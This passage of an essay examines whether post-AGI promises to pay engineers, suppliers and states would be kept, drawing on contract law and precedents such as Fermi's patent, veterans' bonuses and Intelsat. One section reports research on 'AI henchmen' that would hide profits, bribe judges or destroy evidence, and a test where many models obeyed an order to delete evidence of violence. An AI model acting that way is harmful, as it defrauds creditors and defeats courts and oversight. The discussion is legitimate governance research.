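| The promisor pays in form only | The project pays the agreed share of profits after moving most of them elsewhere | It changes how it counts profits, creates a new class of shares or stops publishing accounts |
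| The law stops payment | The legislature cancels the promise | No statute authorises the payment, or politicians propose special taxes on AI |

None of these signs is conclusive. A government may dispute a small payment because it thinks the claim is wrong. But the engineer has leverage only while the project needs her, so an uncertain warning before AGI is more useful to her than proof afterwards.

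### Why promisors pay today

A company that cheats its engineers today can expect them to sue, other people to distrust it and future staff to stay away. AGI could weaken all these pressures on whoever controls it.

Court orders work because officials can seize the assets of a losing party that ignores them. A government commands those officials, but it usually obeys its own courts, partly because civil servants, police and voters expect it to. If AI took over most of the government's work, the government would depend less on these people's cooperation.

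Reputation matters less to a promisor that can get what it wants without others' trust. Forethought points out that reputational damage and sanctions would not deter a great power that could gain a decisive advantage by breaking its agreement.

A project that needs a contributor's future cooperation may keep its promise even without courts to enforce it. Suppose a project owes a chip supplier $45 billion and would lose $60 billion if the supplier stopped deliveries. The project will pay, because refusing would cost it more. But if AGI later finds other ways to make chips, so that losing the supplier would cost only $10 billion, the project would save $35 billion by refusing to pay.

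### O'Keefe's argument about lawless AI

Courts could also fail to enforce the promise because the promisor's AI breaks the law on the promisor's behalf. O'Keefe (2022) argues in *Law-Following AI 3* that this possibility makes it harder to reach any agreement before AGI about what the parties will do afterwards.

A state or company can act only through agents, who today are its officials and employees. Its promises are credible only if those agents will carry them out, or at least not work around them. After AGI, many of these agents will be AI systems. If developers train them to serve the promisor but not to obey the law, they will break the law whenever that helps the promisor. The other party can foresee this, so it will be very reluctant to sign an agreement.

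In O'Keefe's example, two leading AI companies, X and Y, consider splitting the profits from AGI and adopting common safety measures to avoid a race. X worries that Y will build an AI agent to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could create another agent that secretly earns money and posts cheques straight to Y's shareholders. Even if X found out, it would struggle to claim a share of this money, because the money might never pass through Y. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts, so that X could not enforce a valid claim at reasonable cost. The deal is therefore unlikely to happen.

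The engineer is in a weaker position than X because she has no AI company of her own that could help her investigate. If the project diverted half of its $500 billion profit in this way, she would receive $2.5 million a year instead of $5 million and might never find out.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls AI agents of this kind "AI henchmen". A henchman would obey a law when breaking it was likely to do its owner more harm than good, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But it might hide assets from creditors, bribe judges or destroy evidence if it could get away with it. Unlike a human accomplice, it would have no selfish reason to testify against its owner in return for a lighter sentence. An unpaid contributor is a creditor, and often needs someone inside the organisation to come forward.

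As a remedy, O'Keefe proposes that X and Y use only law-following AI agents and let a neutral inspector check them. He thinks this would give both companies much more assurance, though probably not complete assurance.

### How well the argument holds up

The risk of a broken promise is greatest if one actor controls AGI. If several companies have comparable systems, an unpaid contributor might hire a rival's AI to trace hidden profits, and judges could use AI to examine the evidence. But competition among these companies would also push down prices, so a company that could not safely break its promise might have little profit to share.

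O'Keefe's argument also depends on AI obeying its owner's illegal orders. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models in January 2026. His prompt told each model to monitor staff messages at a fictional bank, protect its profits and obey its chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, gone to confront the chief executive and ended up bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then asked the AI to delete the employee's messages.

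Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each model. Twelve models followed the illegal order in at least half of their runs, and four never did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 obeyed every time, while its later GPT-5.2 refused and tried to get help every time. This was a single invented scenario, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tests AI agents against American copyright law and also reports that they tend to put their task ahead of legal constraints. Developers can evidently build models that refuse such orders, at least in a test, but a promisor that wanted the orders carried out could choose a different model.

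Even an AI that refuses to commit crimes might advise a company to break a contract if paying damages were cheaper than keeping it, because a company that breaks a contract usually owes damages rather than facing punishment. O'Keefe's terms partly address this by requiring both companies to instruct their agents to assume that the agreement binds them, because the general law might not.

A government could lawfully repeal its promise, and its law-abiding AI would then follow the new law. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose "treaty-following AI" for states, which *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes as AI that obeys its owner but refuses to violate a particular treaty. Such AI would be more useful to members of Forethought's international project, although the founders could still amend the treaty with two thirds of the votes.

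People inside the project might refuse to help it cheat. Until AGI exists, the project depends on people, and many of those who build and test its AI will be owed payment themselves, so they have a strong reason to notice if somebody trains it to deceive creditors. This protection will disappear as AI replaces them. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that government AI may be much more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders. If the project hands its auditing and legal work to AI that only its leaders can instruct, contributors should worry even if every payment has arrived on time.

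### When keeping the promise costs very little

The thousand engineers' claims would take only 1% of the project's profits, which a very rich promisor would hardly notice. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, losing 1% of one's wealth matters about a seventieth as much as losing half of it. A leader who feels mildly obliged, or suspects that people's trust may be useful again, could easily find that worth paying.

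Bostrom's example of a galaxy owner who gives away 0.1% relies on the same idea. He adds that charities with stakes in AI companies could make enormous grants, and a government could fund a similar handout to the whole world with a fraction of one percent of its country's GDP.

This is a good reason for hope when the claims are small, unlike the $2.2 trillion promise to a compute supplier. A power that is almost level with a rival may think even 1% is too much to give up if a little more compute could decide the contest. A leader who wants to spread a religion across the galaxy may also value the last 1% of resources as much as any other 1%.

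A more serious weakness is that a generous owner may not favour contributors. Bostrom's generous owner gives the same to everybody. Such an owner might think it unfair to pay an engineer $50 million for four years' work when the money could go to people who have nothing. The engineer can reasonably hope for a share of whatever the owner gives to everyone, but has less reason to expect the extra payment she worked for.

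### When the promisor has no money or has sold the AGI

A promisor may want to pay but be unable to. It may face competition or have borrowed too much while building the AGI. If it is a company and becomes insolvent, lenders with security over its assets collect before contributors with ordinary contracts, and shareholders come last.

The promisor might also sell the AGI before payment is due. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, considers a developer that sells or licenses an almost finished system to a company outside the agreement. If the buyer acted in good faith, an English court would not force the developer to break its contract with the buyer. Contributors might then be able to claim only damages from the developer. The successor clause recommended earlier would make the sale a breach, but it could not bind a buyer that never agreed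 to it.

Those damages could be small. When a loss is hypothetical, English courts estimate the chance that it would have happened, but they ignore chances that are only "remote speculation". Suppose the sale takes place two years before AGI, when the engineer has a 20% chance of receiving $50 million. She could get $10 million if the judge agrees with that estimate, $500,000 if the judge puts the chance at 1%, and nothing if the judge considers AGI remote speculation.

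A company may save money by breaking its promise, which lawyers call efficient breach. Suppose it owes contributors $5 billion but thinks there is only a 30% chance that a court will make it pay. If fighting the case costs $100 million, breaking the promise costs $1.6 billion on average, which is $3.4 billion less than keeping it.

A state's promise can also fail after an election. The new government inherits the state's contracts, so the state still owes the money. But the new ministers did not make the promise, and they may control the legislature that can cancel it.

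### Paying in form only

A promisor can also try to keep the letter of its promise while paying very little. In 2020 the AI researcher Jan Leike warned that the Windfall Clause would give companies an enormous incentive to do this. In his example, from *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape its obligation for a single year.

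That figure is too high, because at the clause's illustrative rates the company would owe less than half its profits. But even $1 trillion would be 100,000 times the $10 million that Leike imagines the drafters spending. He doubts that courts have ever handled a case where one side outspent the other by much more than 1,000 to one. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two people who had distributed leaflets criticising it. The defendants spent about £30,000 over ten years and McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars, a ratio still below 1,000 to one.

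A commenter replied that extra legal spending eventually makes little difference, because the result depends on the judge and the evidence. This is probably true of arguments in court, but it is less true of reorganising a business so that it owes nothing, which AGI would make much cheaper for whoever controls it.

One possible reorganisation uses preferred shares, which receive profits before ordinary shares do. *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms* suggests letting companies issue preferred shares that rank ahead of those held by the clause's beneficiaries, so that the companies can still raise capital. A promisor could also issue such shares to reduce what contributors receive. If new preferred shares took the first $400 billion of a $500 billion profit, the engineer's ordinary share would pay her $1 million a year instead of $5 million.

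A term requiring a company to act in good faith may offer little protection in England. *England & Wales & Windfalls* describes the courts there as "notoriously hostile" to such terms. They might not interpret one broadly enough to stop the company from defeating the purpose of its promise.

### Obstacles in American law

**Future income.** Forethought says that in most common law countries a person generally cannot transfer a right to income from a contract that does not yet exist, and concludes that courts would not recognise some deals over future resources. In the United States, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law, treats such a transfer as a promise to hand over the right when it arises. The deal may therefore still be enforceable, but the buyer does not yet own the right and could lose out if the seller went bankrupt.

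This rule does not prevent a company from promising the engineer part of its future profits, because that is a promise to pay rather than a transfer of somebody else's debt. The rule mainly matters if she wants to resell an uncertain claim. Resale is harder still if the federal government owes her the money, because the Assignment of Claims Act generally forbids transferring a claim against the government before it has accepted the claim and fixed the amount. An exception for banks and other lenders covers only the whole unpaid amount, so without a new law she probably could not sell half of her claim to a fund.

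Congress can repeal a promise made by an earlier Congress, and the Constitution's ban on laws that impair contracts applies only to the states. But a federal contract can give the other party a right to damages. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after a new law broke its agreements with savings institutions. An ordinary statute offers less protection because courts do not presume that it creates a contract. Federal employees usually serve by appointment rather than contract, so an engineer with an ordinary government job should check that she has a separate contract for her claim.

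The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless it consents to them. The Tucker Act gives that consent for most contract claims, usually for money only and within six years. Secrecy could still defeat a claim. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court rejected a claim for a Civil War spy's unpaid wages because a trial would have exposed the secret contract. Courts have applied this rule mainly to espionage, and it is unclear how far it would apply to a classified AGI project. If a foreign state made the promise, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act allows suits over the state's commercial activity but protects much of its property from seizure.

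**Appropriations.** The Treasury can pay out money only if Congress has appropriated it, meaning authorised the spending by law. The Antideficiency Act generally forbids officials to commit money before Congress has appropriated it. An official who promised the engineer $50 million without legal authority would therefore probably not bind the government. The engineer's claim would be stronger if Congress itself ordered the payment. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the government still owed health insurers money under a law stating that it "shall pay" them, although Congress had not appropriated enough.

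### Obstacles in English law

**Future income.** Under English common law, too, a person cannot transfer income that does not yet exist. But the House of Lords confirmed in *Tailby v Official Receiver* (1888) that if the buyer has paid, the transfer can take effect when the money becomes due. Forethought's conclusion is therefore too pessimistic for many ordinary commercial deals in England as well.

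**Later legislatures.** The UK Parliament can cancel any contract by statute. Judges can declare the statute incompatible with human rights, but they cannot strike it down. The War Damage Act 1965 removed a right to compensation that the House of Lords had recognised a year earlier.

Ministers may also be unable to bind their successors on matters of major policy. During the First World War, the British government promised to let a Swedish ship, the *Amphitrite*, leave port if it brought approved goods, then refused to release it. The owner sued and lost because the court held that the government could not sign away its future freedom to act in matters concerning the welfare of the state. The court accepted that commercial contracts were binding, an exception that would clearly cover a promise to pay for chips but might not cover a promise to share control over AGI.

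**Immunity.** The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the British government over contracts. A court can declare that the government owes money, but it cannot order the government to perform a contract, and a successful claimant cannot seize government property. Collecting the money therefore depends on the government choosing to obey the judgment. The State Immunity Act 1978 allows suits against foreign states over commercial transactions, but it also protects much of their property from seizure.

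**Appropriations.** Parliament also has to authorise government spending. In *Churchward v The Queen* (1865), a mail service operator's contract promised payment out of money provided by Parliament. Parliament refused to provide the money, and he lost his claim. An engineer whose contract contained similar words would depend on Parliament's next budget vote to be paid.

### Why a successful company invites expropriation

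If a company makes the promise, its government may take the profits before contributors receive their share. Bostrom describes the wealth and power of a successful AGI company as "a tempting political target". The temptation grows with the company's success. A special 50% tax on a company with $1 billion in profits would raise $500 million, which may not be worth a political fight, but the same tax on $500 billion in profits would raise $250 billion. By then, the government would no longer need to reassure investors to get AGI built, and it could justify taking the profits on grounds of national security.

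Governments already have great power over companies that matter to their security. The US government is American defence firms' main customer, places staff in their facilities, restricts foreign investors and can order firms to give its contracts priority. Bostrom notes that defence firms have protected themselves fairly well by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across politically important districts. An AGI company could lobby too, but it would probably employ too few people for many districts to depend on it. It could also warn that closing it would help China, which might prevent a shutdown but not a special tax.

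The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation if it takes private property, but an ordinary tax does not count as a taking. An engineer whose claim depends on profits after tax could lose half of it to a 50% tax even if the company kept its promise. In Britain, Parliament could nationalise the company by statute, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986) that compensation for nationalisation need not always match full market value.

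Bostrom's plan is to protect an AGI company by selling shares to influential people, much as multinational companies sometimes make prominent local families co-investors in countries with uncertain rule of law. He accepts that people who felt left out might resent a company owned entirely by private investors, and suggests that states and pension funds should own some of it too.

But these investors would be defending their shares, not the engineer's contract, and there would be more left for them if the company paid her less. She would be better protected if she held the same kind of shares, because the investors could not easily let the government take hers without losing their own.

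## How earlier promises of later payment were kept or broken

After a war, a government often owes money to soldiers and inventors whose help it no longer needs. Most of the closest precedents for a post-AGI promise therefore come from wars, although bondholders, banks, vaccine makers and states have also had to trust a stronger party to pay them later. Many of these cases are well known because somebody disputed the payment, so they are better evidence of why promises hold or fail than of how often they do.

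### Soldiers paid in certificates

In 1780 the Continental Congress promised half pay for life to officers who served until the end of the American War of Independence. Congress had no power to tax, and by March 1783 officers camped at Newburgh, New York, feared that it would send them home with nothing. An anonymous address urged them not to disband until they had justice. George Washington calmed them. They still had leverage because they had not yet gone home, and within two weeks Congress replaced the pension with five years' full pay in interest-bearing certificates.

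Enlisted men received certificates for their back pay too, but Congress still had no money to redeem them. Many soldiers needed cash and sold their certificates to speculators, often for ten to twenty cents on the dollar. In 1790 the new federal government, which could tax, exchanged the certificates for bonds at face value, although a third of the principal would earn no interest until 1801. A soldier who had sold a $200 certificate for $30 got nothing more, while the buyer got $200 in bonds.

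James Madison proposed giving people who had bought government debt its highest market price and paying the rest to the original holders. The House of Representatives rejected this by 36 votes to 13. Alexander Hamilton, the Treasury secretary, wanted the government to be able to borrow again, so it had to satisfy whoever currently held its debt. The government kept its promise to pay, but the money often went to the buyers instead of the soldiers who had earned it.

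Veterans of the First World War did much better. The World War Adjusted Compensation Act of 1924 credited them with $1 for each day of service at home and $1.25 for each day abroad, after the first 60 days. Anyone owed more than $50 received a certificate payable to him in 1945, or to his heirs if he died sooner. A man with a $400 credit could expect about $1,000 in 1945.

During the Depression, veterans wanted immediate payment of their certificates, which were due in 1945. In the summer of 1932 about 20,000 of them marched to Washington and camped there. The House voted to pay, but the Senate refused, 62 to 18, and in July the army drove the marchers out with tear gas and burned their camp. In January 1936, an election year, Congress overrode President Franklin Roosevelt's veto and paid more than three million veterans the full 1945 value of their certificates, less any loans against them.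 The payment was worth about 40% more than Congress had promised, because it came eight and a half years early and the certificates had been calculated at 4% interest.

There were many veterans, with organisations in every state and a grievance that other voters understood. A thousand engineers owed $50 million each would have none of these advantages, and many voters would probably resent them.

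### War inventors in Britain

Britain used inventions freely during both world wars and worked out what to pay for them afterwards. The Science Museum Group's *Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors* explains that patent holders could not stop the government from using their inventions but were entitled to negotiate a fair payment, while inventors without patents had no right to anything and depended on "the bounty of the Crown", on which a royal commission advised. This distinction still held in 1969, when a minister told Parliament that patent holders had a legal claim, while other inventors might receive an award as a favour (Hansard, 1969).

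The first commission sat from 1919 to 1937. By 1930 it had dealt with 1,794 cases and paid about £1,334,000, according to Hansard (1930). The Timaru Herald's *War Inventions* (1937) put the final total at around £1.5 million and reported that 1,390 of more than 1,800 applications were withdrawn or rejected out of hand. If that count is right, the roughly 400 remaining claims received less than £4,000 each on average.

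The British government awarded the tank's designers £18,000. Sir William Tritton and Major Wilson shared £15,000, two others got £1,000 each and two more got £500 each (The Spectator, 1919). The government paid in full, and Hansard (1930) lists no tank claims still outstanding. According to The Tank Museum's *The Tritton Collection*, the awards were supposed to be a thank-you, but claimants had to argue their cases against the Crown's representatives, and some became ill from the stress.

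After the Second World War a new commission heard 440 claims over 397 days of public sittings, according to The National Archives' *Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors (Cohen Commission)*. Government departments settled many other claims themselves, and the commission considered only claims that they had referred to it, as the prime minister told Parliament in Hansard (1955). Departments had reason to bargain hard. The Ministry of Supply's patents division had saved an estimated £2 million in settlements with patent holders, according to Hansard (1949), more than the first commission paid out in 18 years.

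Some awards were large. Science Museum Group's *Transcripts of hearings relating to radar claims* lists 20 awards for radar, totalling £93,100, of which Sir Robert Watson-Watt received £50,000. Frank Whittle, who developed the jet engine while serving in the Royal Air Force, thought it would be wrong to claim anything. *Jet Inventor*, a newspaper report of May 1948, says he had also refused £48,000 for his shares in the jet project, and that the commission would probably consider an award of up to £50,000. He received £100,000 tax-free, which British Paramount News' *Whittle Gets £100,000 (Exclusive)* (1948) called a record. The decision was apparently influenced by a letter, reproduced in *A Wrack Behind* from a book by Kings Norton, which predicted that posterity would value the jet engine as a great commercial asset.

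Whittle's award shows that a state may pay generously without owing anything. Such awards can also cost a state little relative to its finances. Britain's £1.5 million for all the inventors of the First World War was tiny next to its postwar national debt of more than £7 billion. But nobody could have predicted Whittle's £100,000 when he was doing the work, so an award like his does little to attract the next inventor unless the state makes such awards regularly.

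### The slow-neutron patent

The American atomic bomb project is probably the nearest precedent for a government AGI project. In 1934 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Rome found that paraffin slows neutrons, which makes them far better at turning ordinary elements radioactive. They patented the method, which later became essential to nuclear reactors. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti 2006) describes their attempts to get paid for the American patent, issued in 1940.

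During the Second World War, the US government used existing patents on the understanding that it would pay for them later. It took ownership of new inventions immediately for one dollar each, including 18 of Fermi's. The sums discussed for the older patent rose and fell over nine years.

| Date | Event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| May 1944 | Fermi is willing to consider an outright sale | About $450,000 |
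| October 1945 | Vannevar Bush, head of wartime research, agrees on a price | About $900,000 |
| June 1946 | The inventors' lawyer offers to sell | At least $450,000 |
| October 1948 | The inventors' agent files a formal claim | $1.9 million |
| August 1950 | The agent sues the government | $10 million |
| 1951 | The inventors ask to settle | About $300,000 |
| 1953 | The government pays | $300,000 |

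All but one of the inventors kept around $28,000 each after tax. The payment was a third of the sum agreed in 1945. American consumer prices had risen by nearly half since then, so it was worth less than a quarter as much. Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953) reported that the payment covered both the partial revocation of the patent and the government's unlicensed use of it.

Secrecy weakened the inventors' position from the start. Fermi and his colleague Emilio Segrè knew why their patent had become so valuable, but could not tell their agent without breaking the Espionage Act. The government's patent chief, Robert Lavender, later told senators that an inventor who refused the government's offer could go to court but could not obtain the facts needed to prove his case. When a senator asked whether someone might make the greatest invention in the field and receive nothing, Lavender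 replied, "If he did not want to accept the award that was offered to him."

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also moved responsibility for the promise from Bush, who had been sympathetic to the inventors, to a new Atomic Energy Commission. The Act made producing fissionable materials "a Government monopoly", as Judge Wright put it in *N. V. Philips' Gloeilampenfabrieken v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1963). It revoked patents useful only for that purpose and let the government use related ones without liability for infringement. The owners could apply for compensation to a new Patent Compensation Board, which did not start work until 1949.

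The commission's lawyer then denied that the method was essential to making fissionable material, and argued that the 1947 peace treaty with Italy had extinguished the claims of the inventors who were still Italian citizens. He also objected to Fermi's seat on the commission's advisory committee. The Justice Department agreed that this was a conflict of interest, and held that it invalidated even his colleagues' claims, until Congress changed the law. Fermi had weakened his own claim by continuing to advise the government that owed him money. An AGI engineer who stayed on as an adviser could easily face the same rule.

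In 1950 another of the inventors, Bruno Pontecorvo, fled to the Soviet Union less than a month after the $10 million lawsuit made headlines. He never received his share of the money, and the others became eager to settle for almost any amount. Turchetti thinks government officials saw no economic advantage in buying a patent on a process they were already using, and that the government finally paid largely because it was preparing to sell nuclear technology abroad and a public quarrel over the patent would have been embarrassing.

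The Patent Compensation Board's wider record is mixed. *Incentives & Awards*, an official review from the mid-1970s, praises it for being about as prompt as the federal courts. The Board had docketed 38 cases and decided 29, with a median time of three years and four months, although one case took 18 years. According to the review, four major claims involving billions of dollars' worth of reactors and enriched uranium cost the government less than $1 million in total. Turchetti counts only one other set of patents that earned compensation and puts the total cost at $700,000. The review's figure may include later settlements, but by either figure the inventors received less than a thousandth of the value of the reactors and uranium the government bought with their help.

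According to Turchetti, wartime Britain promised the nuclear physicists Hans von Halban and Lev Kowarski more than double their existing salaries for their patents on fission, plus 14% of the profits from using them. The offer closely resembles a modern promise of decent pay plus a share of the results after AGI. Although the percentage was defined, the patents led to litigation, and the American commission rejected a related French claim.

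### When the state changes the law

American bonds once commonly promised payment in gold coin of a fixed weight, to protect lenders if the dollar fell. In June 1933 Congress cancelled these clauses, and in January 1934 President Roosevelt raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. Creditors sued, and the Supreme Court decided the gold clause cases in February 1935.

John Perry owned a $10,000 government bond from 1918 that promised repayment in gold. After the dollar was devalued, he demanded $16,931.25, the amount now equal to the gold he had been promised. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to cancel the government's own promise, but it gave him nothing beyond the $10,000. The court said he had not shown a loss, partly because the law no longer let him hold or export gold. Later that year, Congress withdrew its consent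 to further suits of this kind.

Private creditors did worse. In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad*, the holder of a railway bond demanded $38.10 for a $22.50 interest coupon, and the court upheld Congress's power to cancel the gold clause. Congress may therefore find it easier to void a company's promise to contributors than one made by the government itself. Either promise would be of little help to contributors who could not prove what they had lost.

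*United States v. Winstar* (1996) ended better for creditors. During the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, the federal insurance fund could not afford to rescue every failing bank, so regulators asked healthier ones to take them over. In return, regulators let the buyers treat the gap between a failed bank's debts and its assets as a paper asset, called supervisory goodwill, and count it towards the capital that banks have to hold, in some cases for decades. Glendale Federal accepted such terms in 1981 for a Florida bank whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million.

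In 1989 Congress restricted the use of this goodwill. Regulators seized some of the banks that had relied on it, while Glendale survived by raising new capital. The Supreme Court held that Congress could change the rules but that the government had to pay for the risk it had agreed to bear. About 120 similar suits followed. A trial judge awarded Glendale about $909 million in 1999, but an appeals court threw it out. Glendale later won a judgment of about $381 million, which was upheld in 2004, 23 years after the deal.

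The banks had written agreements, accounts that helped to show their losses and enough money to litigate for more than a decade. Glendale's owners issued tradable warrants that paid out according to the result of the lawsuit. A chip supplier could probably sustain a similar lawsuit, but an individual engineer could do so only by suing together with many other contributors.

### A vaccine fund with the money pledged first

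In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to companies that would supply pneumococcal vaccine to poor countries. Pneumococcal disease, which includes pneumonia and meningitis, killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year. Vaccine makers feared that once they had built factories, buyers would push prices down towards the cost of production. The pledge, known as an advance market commitment, addressed this by fixing the payment beforehand.

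| Donor | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Italy | $635 million |
| United Kingdom | $485 million |
| Canada | $200 million |
| Russia | $80 million |
| Norway | $50 million |
| Gates Foundation | $50 million |

Donors paid in instalments, but the World Bank promised to pass the money along on schedule even if a donor defaulted. The companies therefore had to trust the World Bank rather than five future governments.

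In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years. This was 15% of the target of 200 million a year, and it entitled each company to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Buyers would pay at most $3.50 a dose, and the fund would add $3.50 until a company had used up its share, which was enough for about 64 million of its 300 million doses. The companies got the extra money early, when they most needed to recover the cost of their factories, and then had to keep supplying at the lower price.

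The fund paid as promised, but people disagree about whether it increased supply. In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, who helped design the scheme, credited the vaccination programme with reaching more than 150 million children and saving about 700,000 lives. They also found that the vaccine spread through poor countries faster than a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment. Critics reply that GSK and Pfizer had already developed their vaccines for rich countries, so the fund could not have caused the research. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières also argued that the price was too high. Comparing the two vaccines can't show whether the fund increased supply, because ordinary aid paid for much of the programme and the vaccines differed in other ways.

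An AGI project could face the same doubt even if it paid every contributor on time.

### Intelsat's members

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, promised its investors a return and a better deal later. It kept both promises, although the United States could have built a satellite system alone (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025).

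President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961, mainly to win prestige and influence in developing countries during the Cold War. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements, which the Europeans had negotiated as a bloc to increase their bargaining power. Members put in capital and paid for the satellite time they used. In exchange they received service, a return on their capital and free access to the technology. Each member's firms got contracts in proportion to that member's investment, but only if the firms were competitive on price and quality.

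Votes depended on use of the system, which members first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%. New members could take up to 17% of all votes, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion, but Forethought says the American share could never fall below 50.5%. One of these figures must be slightly off, because reducing 60.1% by 17% leaves 49.9%. For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed support from other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, which was exactly the share Canada, Australia and Japan held together.

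Members' returns came from the charges they paid. Suppose a member supplied 10% of the capital and accounted for 10% of the use, and charges exceeded costs by $30 million. The member would receive $3 million, but it would also have paid a tenth of the charges. Members whose share of the capital matched their share of the use were largely paying themselves, so there was little for anyone to withhold. If an AGI project earned its profits from outsiders, its contributors would have much more to fight over.

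Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited region by 1969. The interim agreements required the United States to convene talks on permanent terms in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. The American share had already fallen as membership grew, and the new terms lowered it further by capping the American vote at 40%, however much of the system the United States used. They also moved management from an American company to Intelsat itself over the next few years. Members gained a procedure for setting up regional systems, some of which later competed with Intelsat.

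The United States had expected to give up control of Intelsat. It had wanted speed and a decisive say over the choice of satellite, and by 1973 it had got both. It still needed other countries' radio frequencies and ground stations, and its technological lead was shrinking. All sides had foreseen in 1964 that the Europeans would be in a stronger position at the second negotiation. In 2001, when the Cold War was over and Intelsat faced competition from fibre-optic cables and other satellites, it became a private company and its members' stakes became shares.

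A country that joins an AGI project on interim terms would take a very different risk, because under the draft treaty, members would settle the permanent terms after AGI, when the United States might no longer need their chips or engineers. Forethought notes that if American dominance grows over time, the United States may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for a quick start.

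### What made payment likelier

The table compares the cases by four conditions that seem to have helped. The judgements about trust are inferences from what happened, so they would have been harder to make beforehand.

| Case | Organised claimants | Money set aside | Courts | Payer still needed trust | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental certificates | Yes, until the army went home | No | No practical remedy | Yes, to borrow again | Face value in bonds after seven years, often to speculators |
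| First World War bonus | Yes, millions of voters | Partly, through yearly payments into a fund | Played little part | Yes, to win elections | Paid in full, more than eight years early |
| British war inventors | No | No | Legal right for patent holders, favour for others | Yes, in case of another war | Modest awards and many rejections |
| Slow-neutron patent | A small group with one agent | No | A special board, hampered by secrecy | Somewhat, to sell technology abroad | A third of the 1945 price, eight years later |
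| Gold clause on government bonds | No | No | Found a broken promise but no loss | Yes, but lenders kept lending | Face value in weaker dollars |
| *Winstar* banks | Yes, about 120 suits | No | Awarded damages | Yes, to make deals with banks | Partial compensation after long delays |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | Two large companies | Yes, with the World Bank covering defaults | Written contracts | Yes, to get more doses | Paid as agreed |
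| Intelsat | Yes, Europe bargained as a bloc | Members' own capital and charges | A treaty with voting rules | Yes, for frequencies and ground stations | Returns and better terms for allies |

Some comparisons among the eight cases are useful, though the cases were chosen for their similarity to a post-AGI promise and can't be used to measure how much any one condition matters. Perry and the *Winstar* banks both persuaded the Supreme Court that Congress had broken a promise, but only the banks won damages, because they could show a loss. The American veterans had a weaker legal position than Fermi's group, whose members held a patent, but the veterans had far more votes. Vaccine makers didn't need votes because the World Bank guaranteed the money.

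The size of a promise also affects whether it is kept. Britain could easily afford to reward its inventors, but the veterans' bonus came to about 2% of American output in 1936, and two presidents fought to delay it. Paying one chip supplier a promised $2.2 trillion would take a far larger share of today's economy.

Outright refusal was less common in these cases than paying late or paying less. If the engineer were sure to get a third of her $50 million whenever the project succeeded and the legal order survived, the promise would be worth about $0.86 million to her today. An even chance of getting the full sum under the same conditions would be worth only $0.6 million. It therefore matters a good deal to her whether a reluctant government would haggle, as one did with Fermi, or refuse to pay.

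### A payer that no longer needs anybody

None of these payers became independent of its creditors through what they had helped to build. The bomb made the United States far stronger, but the country still needed physicists, soldiers, taxpayers and allies. The Atomic Energy Commission could do without the cooperation of Fermi's group because it already had their method. In this respect Fermi's treatment is the closest guide to what might happen after AGI, but it is probably too optimistic, because the commission still needed other scientists and would soon need foreign customers.

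In every case, the payer no longer needed the particular contribution but still needed more people like those it owed. A government that cheated its veterans would have trouble recruiting for the next war, and one that cheated vaccine makers would run short of vaccines. A project with AGI in the strict sense would no longer need engineers, so it would not have this reason to pay the ones it owed.

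Bostrom wants any arrangement for governing AGI to keep its integrity through a period of rapid change in which the stakes would be extraordinarily high. No promise in these cases had to hold under those conditions. The agreement to pay for the slow-neutron patent came closest. Within a year of the agreement on a price, Congress had transferred the decision to a new agency, whose lawyers denied that the government owed anything close to that amount.

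## Making the promise hold: legal, financial and technical devices

Fermi's group waited eight years for a third of the agreed price because nothing stopped a new agency from disputing the debt. A promise is credible if the promisor cannot break it, if breaking it would leave the promisor worse off than keeping it, or if somebody else can prevent a breach.

A financial penalty works as a deterrent only if it is both large and likely. Suppose a government owes its engineers $5 billion this year and has a 30% chance of losing $20 billion if it refuses to pay. Refusing would cost it $6 billion on average, so paying is cheaper. But if the engineers hold a share of profits and AGI raises those profits tenfold, the debt becomes $50 billion, and the same penalty is far too small.

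Patell and Guest (2026) call this the power shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, a much bigger promise than one to pay an engineer. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government's aims change because different people take office or because power changes the people already there.

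The model suggests that a promisor cannot earn trust just by spending money up front. A government that planned to cheat would spend the same amount, since it has even more to gain from being trusted. The cost has to depend on what the government does later. The engineer therefore learns very little about the government's intentions from an expensive recruitment campaign, but a lot from a deposit that the government forfeits if it cheats.

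### English government debt after 1688

In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) give the best-known account of how a state bound itself to keep its promises. They argue that a ruler can either build a record of keeping promises or accept rules that leave no room to break them. Rulers rarely sustained a good record for long because they kept running out of money.
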